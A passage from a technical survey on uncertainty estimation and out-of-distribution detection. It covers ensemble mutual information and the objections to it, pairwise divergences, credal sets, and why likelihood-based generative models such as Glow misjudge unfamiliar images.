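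*Uncertainty-Preserving QBNNs* (2025) calls Dirty-MNIST the primary community standard for evaluating both kinds of uncertainty in Bayesian networks. The paper measures aleatoric uncertainty by the AUROC for telling ambiguous digits from ordinary ones, and epistemic uncertainty by the AUROC for telling Fashion-MNIST clothing from both kinds of digit. It expects clothing to have high mutual information and softmax entropy close to zero. The second expectation is questionable, because the definitions don't require members to be certain about a shoe. It might be quite reasonable for members to give varied but uncertain predictions for clothing.

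### Objections to mutual information

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, accept the arithmetic of the split but dispute what its parts measure. One objection is that the aleatoric part, the average entropy of the members, can be a badly wrong estimate of ambiguity when the members have learned little. Barely trained networks with logits near zero all predict close to 50/50, as in the first row of the three-ensemble table. The split then attributes all the uncertainty to ambiguity, when nearly all of it comes from a lack of training.

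They found a milder form of this in experiments with ensembles of ten networks, trained on between 1% and 100% of CIFAR-10. The images' real ambiguity doesn't depend on how many images a network was trained on, yet the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew. The epistemic estimate stayed fairly low even with little data. The drift towards a constant prediction that Kang and colleagues found could have the same effect on unfamiliar images, because the mutual information is zero when all members predict the same constant.

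Another objection is that mutual information measures conflict more than ignorance. If we know nothing about the true probability of class A, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, total uncertainty is 1 bit, but mutual information is 0.28 bits and the other 0.72 count as aleatoric. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when we know the probability is either exactly 0 or exactly 1. Wimmer and colleagues point out that we know more in this second case, since we have ruled out every value in between.

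Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. In the first state, learning the true probability would still leave an average of 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the label, because many of the plausible values are close to 50%. The 0.28 bits correctly measures how much learning the probability would help to predict the label, which is close to what active learning needs. But it is a poor measure of uncertainty about the probability itself, which matters more when deciding whether to trust the prediction.

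Mutual information depends on where the predictions lie as well as how far apart they are. Two members 20 points apart have 0.03 bits of mutual information if they give class A 40% and 60%, but 0.08 bits if they give it 78% and 98%. Wimmer and colleagues want a measure of epistemic uncertainty to stay constant when the spread does, but the theory of Jain and Bates offers a reason why it might change. For two classes and a large training set, mutual information is approximately the variance of the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. The same variance therefore produces more mutual information when the label is nearly certain, since more data could then remove most of the uncertainty about the label.

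They also question whether epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before any training, total and epistemic uncertainty should arguably both be at their maximum. If both use the same scale, the sum forces aleatoric uncertainty to be zero, even for an ambiguous input. In that case, total minus epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on the true ambiguity.

A small ensemble adds sampling error to the estimate of mutual information. If half of all training runs predicted class A with probability 1 and the other half predicted class B with probability 1, the true mutual information would be 1 bit. Two members would agree half the time, giving an estimate of zero, so their average estimate would be 0.5 bits. Five members would average 0.83 bits and give an estimate of zero one time in 16.

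The split also varies between methods. Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on random polygons. With a deep ensemble, both kinds of uncertainty increased. With a Laplace approximation, almost all the increase was epistemic, and total uncertainty was roughly five times the ensemble's. As rectangles became closer to squares, and so more ambiguous, the ensemble's estimates changed roughly as expected, but most of the Laplace approximation's uncertainty was again epistemic. The size of either part is therefore hard to interpret unless you know which method produced it.

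### Pairwise divergence and sets of distributions

One response is to compare the members directly with each other instead of with their average. Gillis and Trappenberg trace this approach to a 2023 proposal by Schweighofer and colleagues, who argued that a small ensemble's average may be a poor stand-in for the ideal prediction. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over all pairs of members:

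(1/M²) Σ_i Σ_j Σ_k p_k⁽ⁱ⁾ log₂ (p_k⁽ⁱ⁾ / p_k⁽ʲ⁾)

It is never smaller than mutual information. However, it has no upper limit, because the logarithm grows without bound as one member's probability for a class approaches zero. A bounded alternative replaces KL with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares both members of a pair with that pair's average. For two members and two classes, the three measures give these values in bits:

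| Members | Mutual information | Pairwise KL | Pairwise Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40/60 and 60/40 | 0.029 | 0.058 | 0.015 |
| 99/1 and 1/99 | 0.919 | 3.248 | 0.460 |
| 99.99/0.01 and 0.01/99.99 | 0.999 | 6.642 | 0.499 |

Between the last two rows, mutual information barely changes while pairwise KL doubles. Pairwise KL is therefore more sensitive to strong disagreement, but a tiny probability for one unlikely class can also dominate the score. The Jensen–Shannon version avoids this problem. With two members, it is exactly half the mutual information, so both scores rank inputs in the same order, but the rankings can differ with more members.

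Gillis and Trappenberg say the main weakness of mutual information is that it underestimates epistemic uncertainty when members give spread-out but different predictions. Pairwise KL doubles the value for the hesitant disagreement in the first row of the table, but it multiplies the value for the confident conflict in the second row by 3.5, so the hesitant disagreement looks even smaller by comparison. Neither pairwise measure changes the aleatoric estimate, so the objection about barely trained networks still stands. The computation also grows with the square of the number of members, which is trivial for five members but not for hundreds, especially with many classes. Gillis and Trappenberg don't claim that any of these measures is the best detector, since that depends on the ensemble and the inputs.

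A more radical response gives up averaging. Wimmer and colleagues argue that a uniform distribution can't represent complete ignorance, because it looks the same as precise knowledge that all the possibilities are equally likely. A set of plausible distributions, called a credal set, lists the possibilities without weighting them. For two classes the set can be an interval of probabilities for class A, and the lowest and highest entropy within it give a range for the aleatoric uncertainty:

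| Interval for class A | Possible aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0% to 100% | 0 to 1 bit |
| 1% to 99% | 0.08 to 1 bit |
| 30% to 70% | 0.88 to 1 bit |
| exactly 50% | 1 bit |

Complete ignorance now produces the widest possible range, instead of the misleadingly precise 0.72 bits. But an interval doesn't show which values are more plausible. If four members give class A 50% and a fifth gives it 99%, the interval from 50% to 99% is the same as if the members had split more evenly between the two ends. Wimmer and colleagues also warn that measuring and dividing uncertainty isn't necessarily simpler with sets than with ordinary probabilities.

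Credal deep ensembles, introduced in 2024, apply this idea by training networks to output intervals. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, they need about as much computation as ordinary deep ensembles and improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs, but few independent benchmarks exist so far. Building a set from an ordinary ensemble's predictions doesn't help when the members agree. If every member gives class A 99%, the interval shrinks to a single point and both pairwise divergences are zero.

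## When does an ensemble miss an unfamiliar input?

An ensemble can miss an unfamiliar input when all its members make the same confident mistake. On ordinary benchmarks, ensembles are moderately better than single networks at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### What ensembles gain

In an early test, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used 20 noisy points from the curve y = x³. Combining several networks improved the predictions most at inputs far from those points. In their image experiments, ensembles were also more uncertain about examples from unknown classes.

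Ovadia and colleagues compared methods on a much larger scale, including ensembles of ten networks, using images, text and online advertising data. Most methods had similarly low calibration error on mildly distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. Under strong distortion, the ensembles were the most accurate and the best calibrated. Increasing the CIFAR-10 ensemble to 50 networks still helped, but five networks gave most of the benefit.

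The results on completely unfamiliar images were less clear. Ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 had high entropy on house numbers, but a single network with temperature scaling had even higher entropy. Most methods trained on MNIST digits gave confident predictions on letters. The main exception was stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution over the weights of one network, but it was also the least accurate method on ordinary digits.

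*Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (Laurent, Lafage and colleagues, 2022) compares single networks with ensembles of four. The table gives the AUROC for using low confidence to detect SVHN house numbers, averaged over five runs.

| Familiar data | Network | One network | Ensemble of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.897 | 0.913 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.919 | 0.947 |
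| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.932 | 0.960 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.795 | 0.824 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 0.779 | 0.808 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 0.642 | 0.679 |

The ensemble was better in every row, by 0.016 to 0.037. When CIFAR-100 was the familiar data, the choice of network mattered more than the number of ensemble members.

### Disagreement or extra capacity?

An ensemble of four networks has four times as many weights as one network, so part of the gain might come from size. In the table, a single ResNet-50 does slightly better on CIFAR-10 than an ensemble of four ResNet-18s (0.919 against 0.913), with about half as many weights. On CIFAR-100 the larger networks do worse, although the Wide ResNet was also trained differently from the others.

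The ImageNet results of Laurent and colleagues agree in direction with those on CIFAR-10. They compared four ResNet-50s with one larger network, ResNet-50×4, on pictures of textures and on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 labelled them confidently and wrongly.

| Model | AUROC, textures | AUROC, ImageNet-O |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 0.809 | 0.508 |
| Four ResNet-50s | 0.834 | 0.525 |
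| One ResNet-50×4 | 0.826 | 0.602 |
| Four ResNet-50×4s | 0.856 | 0.627 |

The larger network did almost as well as the ensemble of smaller ones on textures and clearly better on ImageNet-O. An ensemble of the larger networks did better still, so adding members provides a benefit that size doesn't. The comparison between ensembles and single networks isn't quite fair, because Laurent and colleagues scored the ensembles by mutual information and the single networks by confidence. ImageNet-O was also designed to be especially hard for ResNet-50s.

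Ovadia and colleagues, however, found that doubling the number of filters in their single networks improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium or strong distortion. They tested on distorted pictures of known classes, so both results may be right.

Mutual information isolates disagreement between ensemble members, but it isn't always the best detector. Laurent and colleagues tested several scores on ensembles of small networks packed into one larger network, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data. The members had the same width in both columns of this table.

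| Score | AUROC, 4 members | AUROC, 16 members |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.771 | 0.851 |
| Confidence | 0.806 | 0.839 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Largest logit | 0.856 | 0.861 |

Mutual information ranked last with four ensemble members and improved the most with 16, probably in part because of sampling error in small ensembles. Laurent and colleagues add that mutual information was the best score for their method in preliminary ImageNet tests.

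### Scores that stop changing with distance

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) studied what happens to an ensemble's uncertainty when one input value grows without limit and the others stay fixed. They had medical data in mind, where a change in patients or equipment might affect only some of the measurements.

Suppose the input value x_d is multiplied by an ever larger factor α. As in the theorem for single networks, each ReLU member eventually reaches a linear region that it never leaves. There, the gap between its logits for classes k and l is

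z_k − z_l = α(V_kd − V_ld)x_d + constant

where V_kd is the entry of the member's matrix V for class k and input value d. The gap either grows without limit or stays the same, so softmax approaches a fixed list of probabilities. This happens in every member, and any score that depends smoothly on those lists must then approach a fixed value too. Ulmer and Cinà prove this for confidence, entropy, mutual information and the variance of the members' probabilities. Beyond some distance, moving the input farther away barely changes any of the four.

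Their theorem assumes that V has no zero entries in the last region of any member. To show that a member also becomes certain of one class, they further assume that no two classes have the same entry for the growing input value. The first assumption alone does not guarantee this certainty. With logits x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, for example, no entry is zero, but scaling up x₁ adds the same amount to both logits, so the prediction never changes.

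When every member becomes certain, mutual information takes a very simple form. The average entropy of the members falls to zero, so mutual information equals the entropy of the averaged prediction. Each member now puts all its probability on one class, so the averaged probability of a class is just its share of the votes. Five members can therefore produce only seven limiting values:

| Votes | Ensemble confidence | Mutual information (bits) |
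|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0 |
| 4–1 | 80% | 0.72 |
| 3–2 | 60% | 0.97 |
| 3–1–1 | 60% | 1.37 |
| 2–2–1 | 40% | 1.52 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 40% | 1.92 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 20% | 2.32 |

If all five agree, the ensemble is completely confident and reports no epistemic uncertainty, however far away the input is.

Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods can't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. The theorem alone doesn't prove this, because a fixed uncertainty score can still be high. A 3–2 split in the votes gives 0.97 bits at any distance, which may be far more than any familiar input gets. The theorem does show that uncertainty won't keep growing with distance until it crosses any threshold we choose. Whether the ensemble detects a far-away input depends on the votes, and Ulmer and Cinà acknowledge that the final level of uncertainty seems to depend on how much the members disagree.

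Adding members makes a unanimous vote less likely, but it hardly helps when almost every training run would produce the same vote. If 80% of training runs would produce a network that votes "cat" on a far-away input, five members all vote "cat" 33% of the time, and ten do so 11% of the time. If 99% of training runs would, the figures are 95% and 90%. The members have the same architecture and training data, so they may well rely on the same cues. Members that share an encoder have even more in common.

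Like the single-network theorem, this one describes a limit that valid images can't reach. It also covers only ReLU networks and only movement along one input axis at a time.

### The half-moons experiment

Ulmer and Cinà illustrated the result on the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points in a plane, one for each class. Because each input has only two values, they could plot a model's uncertainty across the plane, including far from both crescents.

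A single network had large open-ended areas of constant confidence, as the theorem predicts. An ordinary ensemble, scored by the variance of its members' probabilities, had them too, as did Monte Carlo dropout, which gets varied predictions from one network by switching off random units. An anchored ensemble, whose training encourages members to differ, showed the effect much less.

Uncertainty kept changing in bands along the decision boundaries, where a small step can switch the predicted class. These bands can extend far from the data, but a point moving parallel to an axis eventually leaves them unless the boundary is also parallel to that axis. In an example with a single network, about 6.3% of the plotted points lay in a region where V had a zero entry, and the theorem's assumption held at the rest.

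### Larger models that disagree less

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes another way for disagreement to disappear, called epistemic uncertainty collapse. It occurs when many trained networks are divided into groups and the predictions within each group are averaged. As the groups get larger, their averages all approach the same prediction, and the mutual information between the groups tends to zero.

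Take again the case where half of all training runs predict class A with certainty and the other half class B. With many groups, the mutual information between them is:

| Networks per group | Mutual information between groups (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.22 |
| 12 | 0.06 |

The networks disagree as much as before, but averaging within each group hides most of that disagreement. With four networks per group, 0.22 bits of it remain between the groups and the other 0.78 bits lie within them.

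Kirsch trained 24 residual networks on CIFAR-10 and grouped them as 24 single networks, then 12 pairs, and so on up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, mutual information on SVHN house numbers shrank and the AUROC for detecting them slowly fell. The drop in AUROC was modest, but Kirsch notes it was big enough to separate the best methods from simple baselines. Part of the drop may be sampling error, because the number of groups fell from 24 to two.

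In a toy experiment, Kirsch fitted networks to four noisy points on a sine curve and increased the group size from 1 to 64 while keeping the number of groups at ten. The groups again disagreed less as they grew, even in the gaps between training points. The same happened with random forests, which average many decision trees, so the effect isn't specific to neural networks.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may behave like an ensemble, because each layer adds up the contributions of many units, much as an ensemble averages its members. If so, an ensemble of wide networks would in effect be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would disagree less than narrow networks trained on the same data.

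To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks on MNIST. The narrowest networks had hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, and Kirsch multiplied both numbers by a width factor to get the others. The table shows average mutual information on three test sets and the AUROC for using it to tell clothing from digits.

| Width factor | MNIST digits | Dirty-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | AUROC for clothing |
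|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.183 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| 32 | 0.011 | 0.084 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| 128 | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.848 |

From the narrowest networks to the widest, mutual information on clothing fell by about half, yet detection improved slightly. Mutual information on familiar digits fell by more, about three quarters, so clothing scored higher relative to digits and the ranking of the scores improved.

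The shrinkage still matters to anyone who uses a fixed threshold. A threshold of 0.15 is well below the average for clothing in the narrowest ensemble and well above it in the widest. Someone who replaced the narrow networks with wide ones and kept the old threshold would miss many more items of clothing, despite the better AUROC.

The ranking may also get worse on harder data. Kirsch reports that Fellaji and Pennerath, who had independently observed the same decline in disagreement, found that detection became significantly worse for similar ensembles trained on CIFAR-10.

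To test this explanation, Kirsch looked for hidden disagreement within a single wide network by extracting ten smaller networks from it, using learned masks that each keep only some of the weights. The mutual information of the extracted networks came close to that of ten separately trained wide networks. However, the search rewarded masks for differing from one another, so some disagreement was to be expected. The extracted networks were also worse than the original wide network at detecting clothing when Kirsch used entropy as the score. Kirsch accepts that the results are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it.

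### Can an ensemble separate ambiguity from missing knowledge?

If the entropy split worked perfectly, mutual information would be high for clothing and low for ambiguous digits. Kirsch's table suggests that this doesn't happen when the ensemble members have trained only on ordinary digits. In the narrowest ensemble, mutual information averaged 0.183 for Dirty-MNIST images, not far below the 0.228 for clothing. Dirty-MNIST also includes ordinary digits, which pull its average down, so the gap between ambiguous digits and clothing is even smaller, or reversed.

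This isn't necessarily an error. A shape halfway between a 4 and a 9 is ambiguous, but it is also unfamiliar to a network trained only on clear digits. Most new ambiguous inputs probably involve both kinds of uncertainty. Jain and Bates also note that the two often can't be cleanly separated.

Separating them didn't improve detection in Kirsch's experiment either. The total entropy of the averaged prediction detected clothing slightly better than mutual information at every network width. Its AUROC was 0.833 for the narrowest networks and 0.851 for the widest.

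### A mistake that all six members made

A recent example from astronomy shows how an ensemble can miss an unfamiliar object. In *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet*, Sasli, Xu and colleagues (2026) used an ensemble of six networks to sort transients, which are short-lived or changing objects such as exploding stars, into seven classes. The input is a spectrum, the object's brightness at each wavelength. They tested the ensemble on 289 spectra from 11 rare classes outside those seven.

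Mutual information separated rare spectra from familiar ones with an AUROC of about 0.78. The fairest comparison is probably with an average of six scores that measure distance in the network's features, which reached 0.882 without needing rare examples. A dedicated detector that combines 16 scores using decision trees reached about 0.996, but it learned from labelled examples of rare spectra, so that gap overstates the weakness of mutual information. In cross-validation, which scores only spectra left out of training, the detector's AUROC was 0.947.

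Mutual information was about as sensitive to ordinary mistakes as to unfamiliar inputs. On 3,396 familiar test spectra, Sasli and colleagues used it to distinguish the ensemble's 456 errors from its correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.806. Plain confidence did better, at 0.895. An astronomer therefore can't tell from high mutual information whether an object is new or a difficult example of a known class.

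The ensemble members' predictions did differ for some rare objects. For the afterglow of a gamma-ray burst, the members gave the leading class an average of 76.1%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points. Their predictions were more divided for a long gamma-ray burst, with 51.8% for one class and 26.6% for another.

The six members agreed much more closely about a blazar, a galaxy whose central black hole sends a jet towards Earth. All six labelled it a cataclysmic variable, a pair of stars in which one draws matter from the other, with average confidence of 92.7% and a standard deviation of 4.9 points. If we group the other classes together, this corresponds to roughly 0.02 bits of mutual information, against 0.16 for the afterglow. The members also disagreed less about the blazar than they typically did when the ensemble wrongly gave the same label to *familiar* spectra, where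 the standard deviation averaged 14.1 points.

The ensemble labelled 10 of the 11 blazars in the test as cataclysmic variables, probably because the two kinds of object look alike in the data. Both can have smooth blue spectra at the wavelengths these instruments record. Additional members trained on the same data would probably make the same mistake.

The dedicated detector did mark this blazar as unusual. Fewer than 5% of the familiar spectra that the ensemble had labelled as cataclysmic variables were at least as anomalous. But at a threshold chosen to flag 1% of familiar spectra, the detector caught only 5 of the 11 blazars.

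## Why are raw pixels a poor space for judging what is unfamiliar?

When all the members of an ensemble make the same mistake, it can't be detected from their predictions, but a check that ignores the predictions might still work. One could train a second model to estimate how densely the training images fill each part of pixel space, and distrust the classifier wherever that density is low. Christopher Bishop proposed this method in 1994. It needs neither labels nor examples of unfamiliar images, but it failed badly on raw pixels.

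### Distance between pictures

Suppose a greyscale picture, 32 pixels on a side, shows a digit 1 on wallpaper with vertical stripes. The stripes are one pixel wide and alternate between black (0) and white (1). Turning the 1 into a 7 might change 40 pixels from 0 to 1, which gives a Euclidean distance of √40, or about 6, from the original. A person would barely notice if the whole picture shifted one pixel to the right, but about 1,000 pixels would switch between black and white, a distance of √1,000, or about 32. A blank grey picture differs from the original by 0.5 at every pixel, a distance of √(1,024 × 0.25) = 16, so it is closer to the original than the shifted picture is.

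By pixel distance, then, the picture of a different digit is closest to the original, followed by the blank picture and then the shifted copy. The effect is weaker in photographs because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. But *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas et al., 2025) describes the same problem in real images, which tend to cluster in pixel space by colour, brightness and texture.

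A density model built from neural networks doesn't have to rely on pixel distance. With enough data, it could learn that shifted stripes are as common as the originals, so the failure of pixel distance didn't rule out Bishop's proposal.

### House numbers that score higher than the training data

Density is probability per unit of volume. The total probability is 1, so a model can't give every possible image a high density. Training a model raises the density it assigns to the training images, also called their likelihood. Researchers usually report likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values in the image. Fewer bits mean a higher density.

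In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained Glow, a model that can compute this density exactly, and tested it on familiar and unfamiliar images.

| Glow trained on | Tested on | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 training images | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 test images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
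| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST test images | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

The model trained on animals and vehicles assigned a higher density to images of house numbers than to its own training images. The gap was 0.997 bits per value, and each image has 3,072 values, so the average log-densities differ by about 3,060 bits per image, a factor of roughly 2^3,060 in density.

The same happened with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from those before it, and with a variational autoencoder. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. Stopping training early wouldn't have helped either, because SVHN had the higher density throughout training. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN correctly gave CIFAR-10 a lower density, so the effect isn't symmetric. *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) independently reported the same reversals.

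### Simple images get high densities

Nalisnick and colleagues noticed that the two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's values vary less around the average. If a log-density peaks near the average image and curves downward around it, data closer to the average score higher. Using a rough approximation based on this idea, they predicted the reversal for a simplified version of Glow, whatever its weights. They also tested the idea by greying images, which moves all pixel values towards the middle of the range. The density of both datasets rose.

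Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attributed the effect to visual complexity. They started with random noise and averaged the pixels in larger and larger blocks until the whole image was one colour. The image's density under a CIFAR-10 model rose at each step. They then measured the complexity of images by their size after lossless compression, as in a PNG file. Across a dozen datasets, the correlation between compressed size and log-density was stronger than −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. A detector based on file size alone would have performed about the same as the trained models.

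In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026), many kinds of deep model ranked CIFAR-10 test images from simple to complex, with images that had smooth backgrounds and large uniform regions at the top. They did so even when trained on a single image, which is evidence that this preference does not come from simple images in the training set.

### High density is not the same as high probability

A model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates pictures that look like house numbers, even though it assigns them higher density than CIFAR-10 pictures. A Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, with its peak at the all-grey image and a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, shows how this is possible. The squared distance of a sample from the peak is a sum of 3,072 squared Gaussian values, each equal to 1 on average. Samples therefore lie about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 from the peak, where density is highest,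 and almost all lie between 53 and 58.

The density at the peak is e^1,536 times as high as at a distance of 55.4. But the volume near the peak is so small that a sample has less than a 1 in 10^400 chance of falling within even half that distance of the peak. An all-grey image has the highest density, but it would be an extremely strange sample from this distribution, whose samples look like static.

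*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed rejecting inputs whose density is unusually high or low. For a batch of M images, the test compares the average of −log p(x) with its average over the training data and rejects the batch if the two differ too much. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of SVHN batches at M = 2 and all of them at M = 10, while rejecting 1% of CIFAR-10 batches.

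Larger batches help because averaging narrows the spread of scores. But a classifier usually has to judge one image at a time, and an unfamiliar image may have an ordinary density. Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, gave CIFAR-10 images nearly the same range of densities as faces, so no test based on density alone could separate them at any batch size. The test flagged only about 20% of 150-image batches from CIFAR-100 when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data.

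Typicality explains how house numbers can have a high density without being probable, but not why a model gives them that density. Some researchers blame estimation error. If no house number could appear in CIFAR-10, a perfect model would give them zero density, so the reversal would have to be an estimation error. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), explanations based on typicality, estimation error and low-level features all have supporters.

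### What normalising flows learn

Glow is a normalising flow, a network that converts an image into a latent vector of the same size through a series of reversible steps. Training makes the latent vectors of the training images follow a standard Gaussian distribution as closely as possible. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) examined what such networks learn.

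The main steps are coupling layers. Each one splits the pixels into two groups, often like the black and white squares of a chessboard, and leaves one group unchanged. From that group, a small network computes a prediction and a scale s for every pixel in the other group, and the layer replaces each of those pixels with

(pixel − prediction) × exp(s)

The log-density of the image is the Gaussian log-density of the final vector plus the sum of all the scales. Large scales therefore raise the density, but only if the predictions are accurate enough to keep the final values small. Suppose a pixel is 0.52, the prediction is 0.50 and the scale s is 3, so the new value is 0.4. If no later layer changes it, the scale adds 3 to the log-density and the Gaussian term −z²/2 subtracts only 0.08. If the pixel were 0.90 instead, the new value would be 8.0 and the Gaussian term would subtract 32.

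A flow thus gives a high density to any image whose pixels it can predict from one another. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so this works for dogs, faces and house numbers, and works best in large patches of one colour. In Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments, a flow trained on clothing could fill in missing pixels in images of digits just as well. The edges of the digits were still visible in its latent vectors.

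They then stopped the flow from using neighbouring pixels by splitting each image into a top and a bottom half. The first layer predicted poorly, as expected, but later layers reproduced the missing half of a digit almost perfectly, which is impossible from the other half alone. The first layer had encoded information about the top half into the bottom half, and the next layer had learned to decode it.

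The training objective doesn't prevent a model from assigning high density to unfamiliar images. Kirichenko and colleagues proved that for any model with bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar images, there is another model that gives each training image the same density as the first model does but gives the unfamiliar images arbitrarily high density. Both models have the same training loss, so the architecture and training procedure determine which kind of model results.

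Flows can separate datasets. When the researchers trained one to assign higher density to CIFAR-10 and lower density to SVHN, it did so clearly. But it assigned CelebA faces about the same density as CIFAR-10, so training it to reject one unfamiliar dataset didn't make it reject another.

Two changes to the architecture helped somewhat. The first sent information about each part of the image through several layers before it could affect the same part again. The second narrowed the small networks inside the coupling layers so that they couldn't simply copy their input. With either change, a flow trained on clothing gave clothing a higher average density than digits. For a flow trained on faces, both changes reduced the gap, but house numbers still had a slightly higher average density than faces.

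Kirichenko and colleagues got the largest improvement by fitting the flow to image features instead of pixels. They extracted 1,792 features from each image with EfficientNet, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images by their low density.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Flow on pixels | Flow on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
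| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 1.000 |

The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so the reduction in dimensions probably explains little of the gain. But EfficientNet had learned from over a million labelled photographs, so the flow on features indirectly used far more information about objects than the flow on pixels. Even so, the flow on features was far from reliable at distinguishing house numbers from CIFAR-10 images.

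Normalizing flows seem to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs better in tables of measurements than in images. On two particle physics datasets, they gave the familiar class a higher average density than the unfamiliar one, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.88. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that such measurements are already fairly high-level descriptions.

### Density depends on the coordinates

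Would a perfect density model solve the problem? Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that it wouldn't, because a density depends on how we choose to write down the data. If z = f(x) is a reversible and smooth change of coordinates, then in one dimension

density at z = density at x / |f′(x)|

The density falls where f stretches the axis, because the same probability is spread over a greater length, and rises where f squeezes the axis.

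Let x follow a standard normal distribution with density φ(x), and let f be its cumulative distribution function Φ, which maps x to the probability of drawing a smaller value. The slope of Φ at x is φ(x), so the density of f(x) is φ(x)/φ(x) = 1 everywhere between 0 and 1.

| x | Density of x | z = Φ(x) | Density of z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.977 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.00013 | 0.99997 | 1 |

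A value of 4 is a clear outlier on the original scale, with about a 3 in 100,000 chance of anything larger. On the new scale, every point has the same density, so density can't identify the outlier. A test of whether a point's density is typical fails for the same reason. Yet no information is lost, since we can recover x from z exactly, and the chance of a more extreme value is still 3 in 100,000.

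Le Lan and Dinh prove that the right change of coordinates can make the density match almost any positive score, including one that ranks outliers highest. In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can also swap the densities of a familiar point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. Training an encoder so that its latent codes follow a standard Gaussian therefore doesn't guarantee that outliers end up in the Gaussian's low-density regions.

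Even ordinary choices of image format have large effects on density. Suppose we store the square of each brightness value v instead of v. The slope of v² is 2v, so the density at a pixel value of 0.1 is multiplied by 5 and the density at 0.9 is divided by 1.8. The log-density of a uniformly dark image (all pixels at 0.1) rises by 2.3 bits per dimension, while that of a uniformly bright one (all at 0.9) falls by 0.8. The shift between them is about three times the gap that Nalisnick and colleagues found between CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

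The argument proves that every density score depends on a choice of representation. It doesn't prove that all representations are equally bad, and Kirichenko and colleagues' results on features show that some work much better than others. It also can't fully explain the results on house numbers. The PixelCNN of Nalisnick and colleagues assigns a probability to each possible brightness level of a pixel. Relabelling the levels would leave those probabilities unchanged, but this model also gave house numbers higher probability than images like those it was trained on. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that their construction doesn't directly apply to such discrete data, although someone still has to choose how finely to divide the levels.

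### Likelihood ratios

Dividing one density by another removes the dependence on coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both by the same factor. In the example above, if we divide by the density of a wider normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 3, the ratio is 3 at x = 0 and 0.002 at x = 4, both before and after the mapping through Φ. The formula that Meinke and Hein used to guarantee low confidence far from the data also depends only on the ratio of the densities.

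Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a ratio to cancel the influence of backgrounds. For a PixelCNN trained on clothing, the log-likelihood of an image had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels, and digits have more black around them. They trained a second model of the same design on corrupted copies of the training images, with typically 10% to 20% of the pixel values replaced at random. This destroys much of the object but leaves the background statistics roughly intact. The score is

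log p(x) under the main model − log p(x) under the background model

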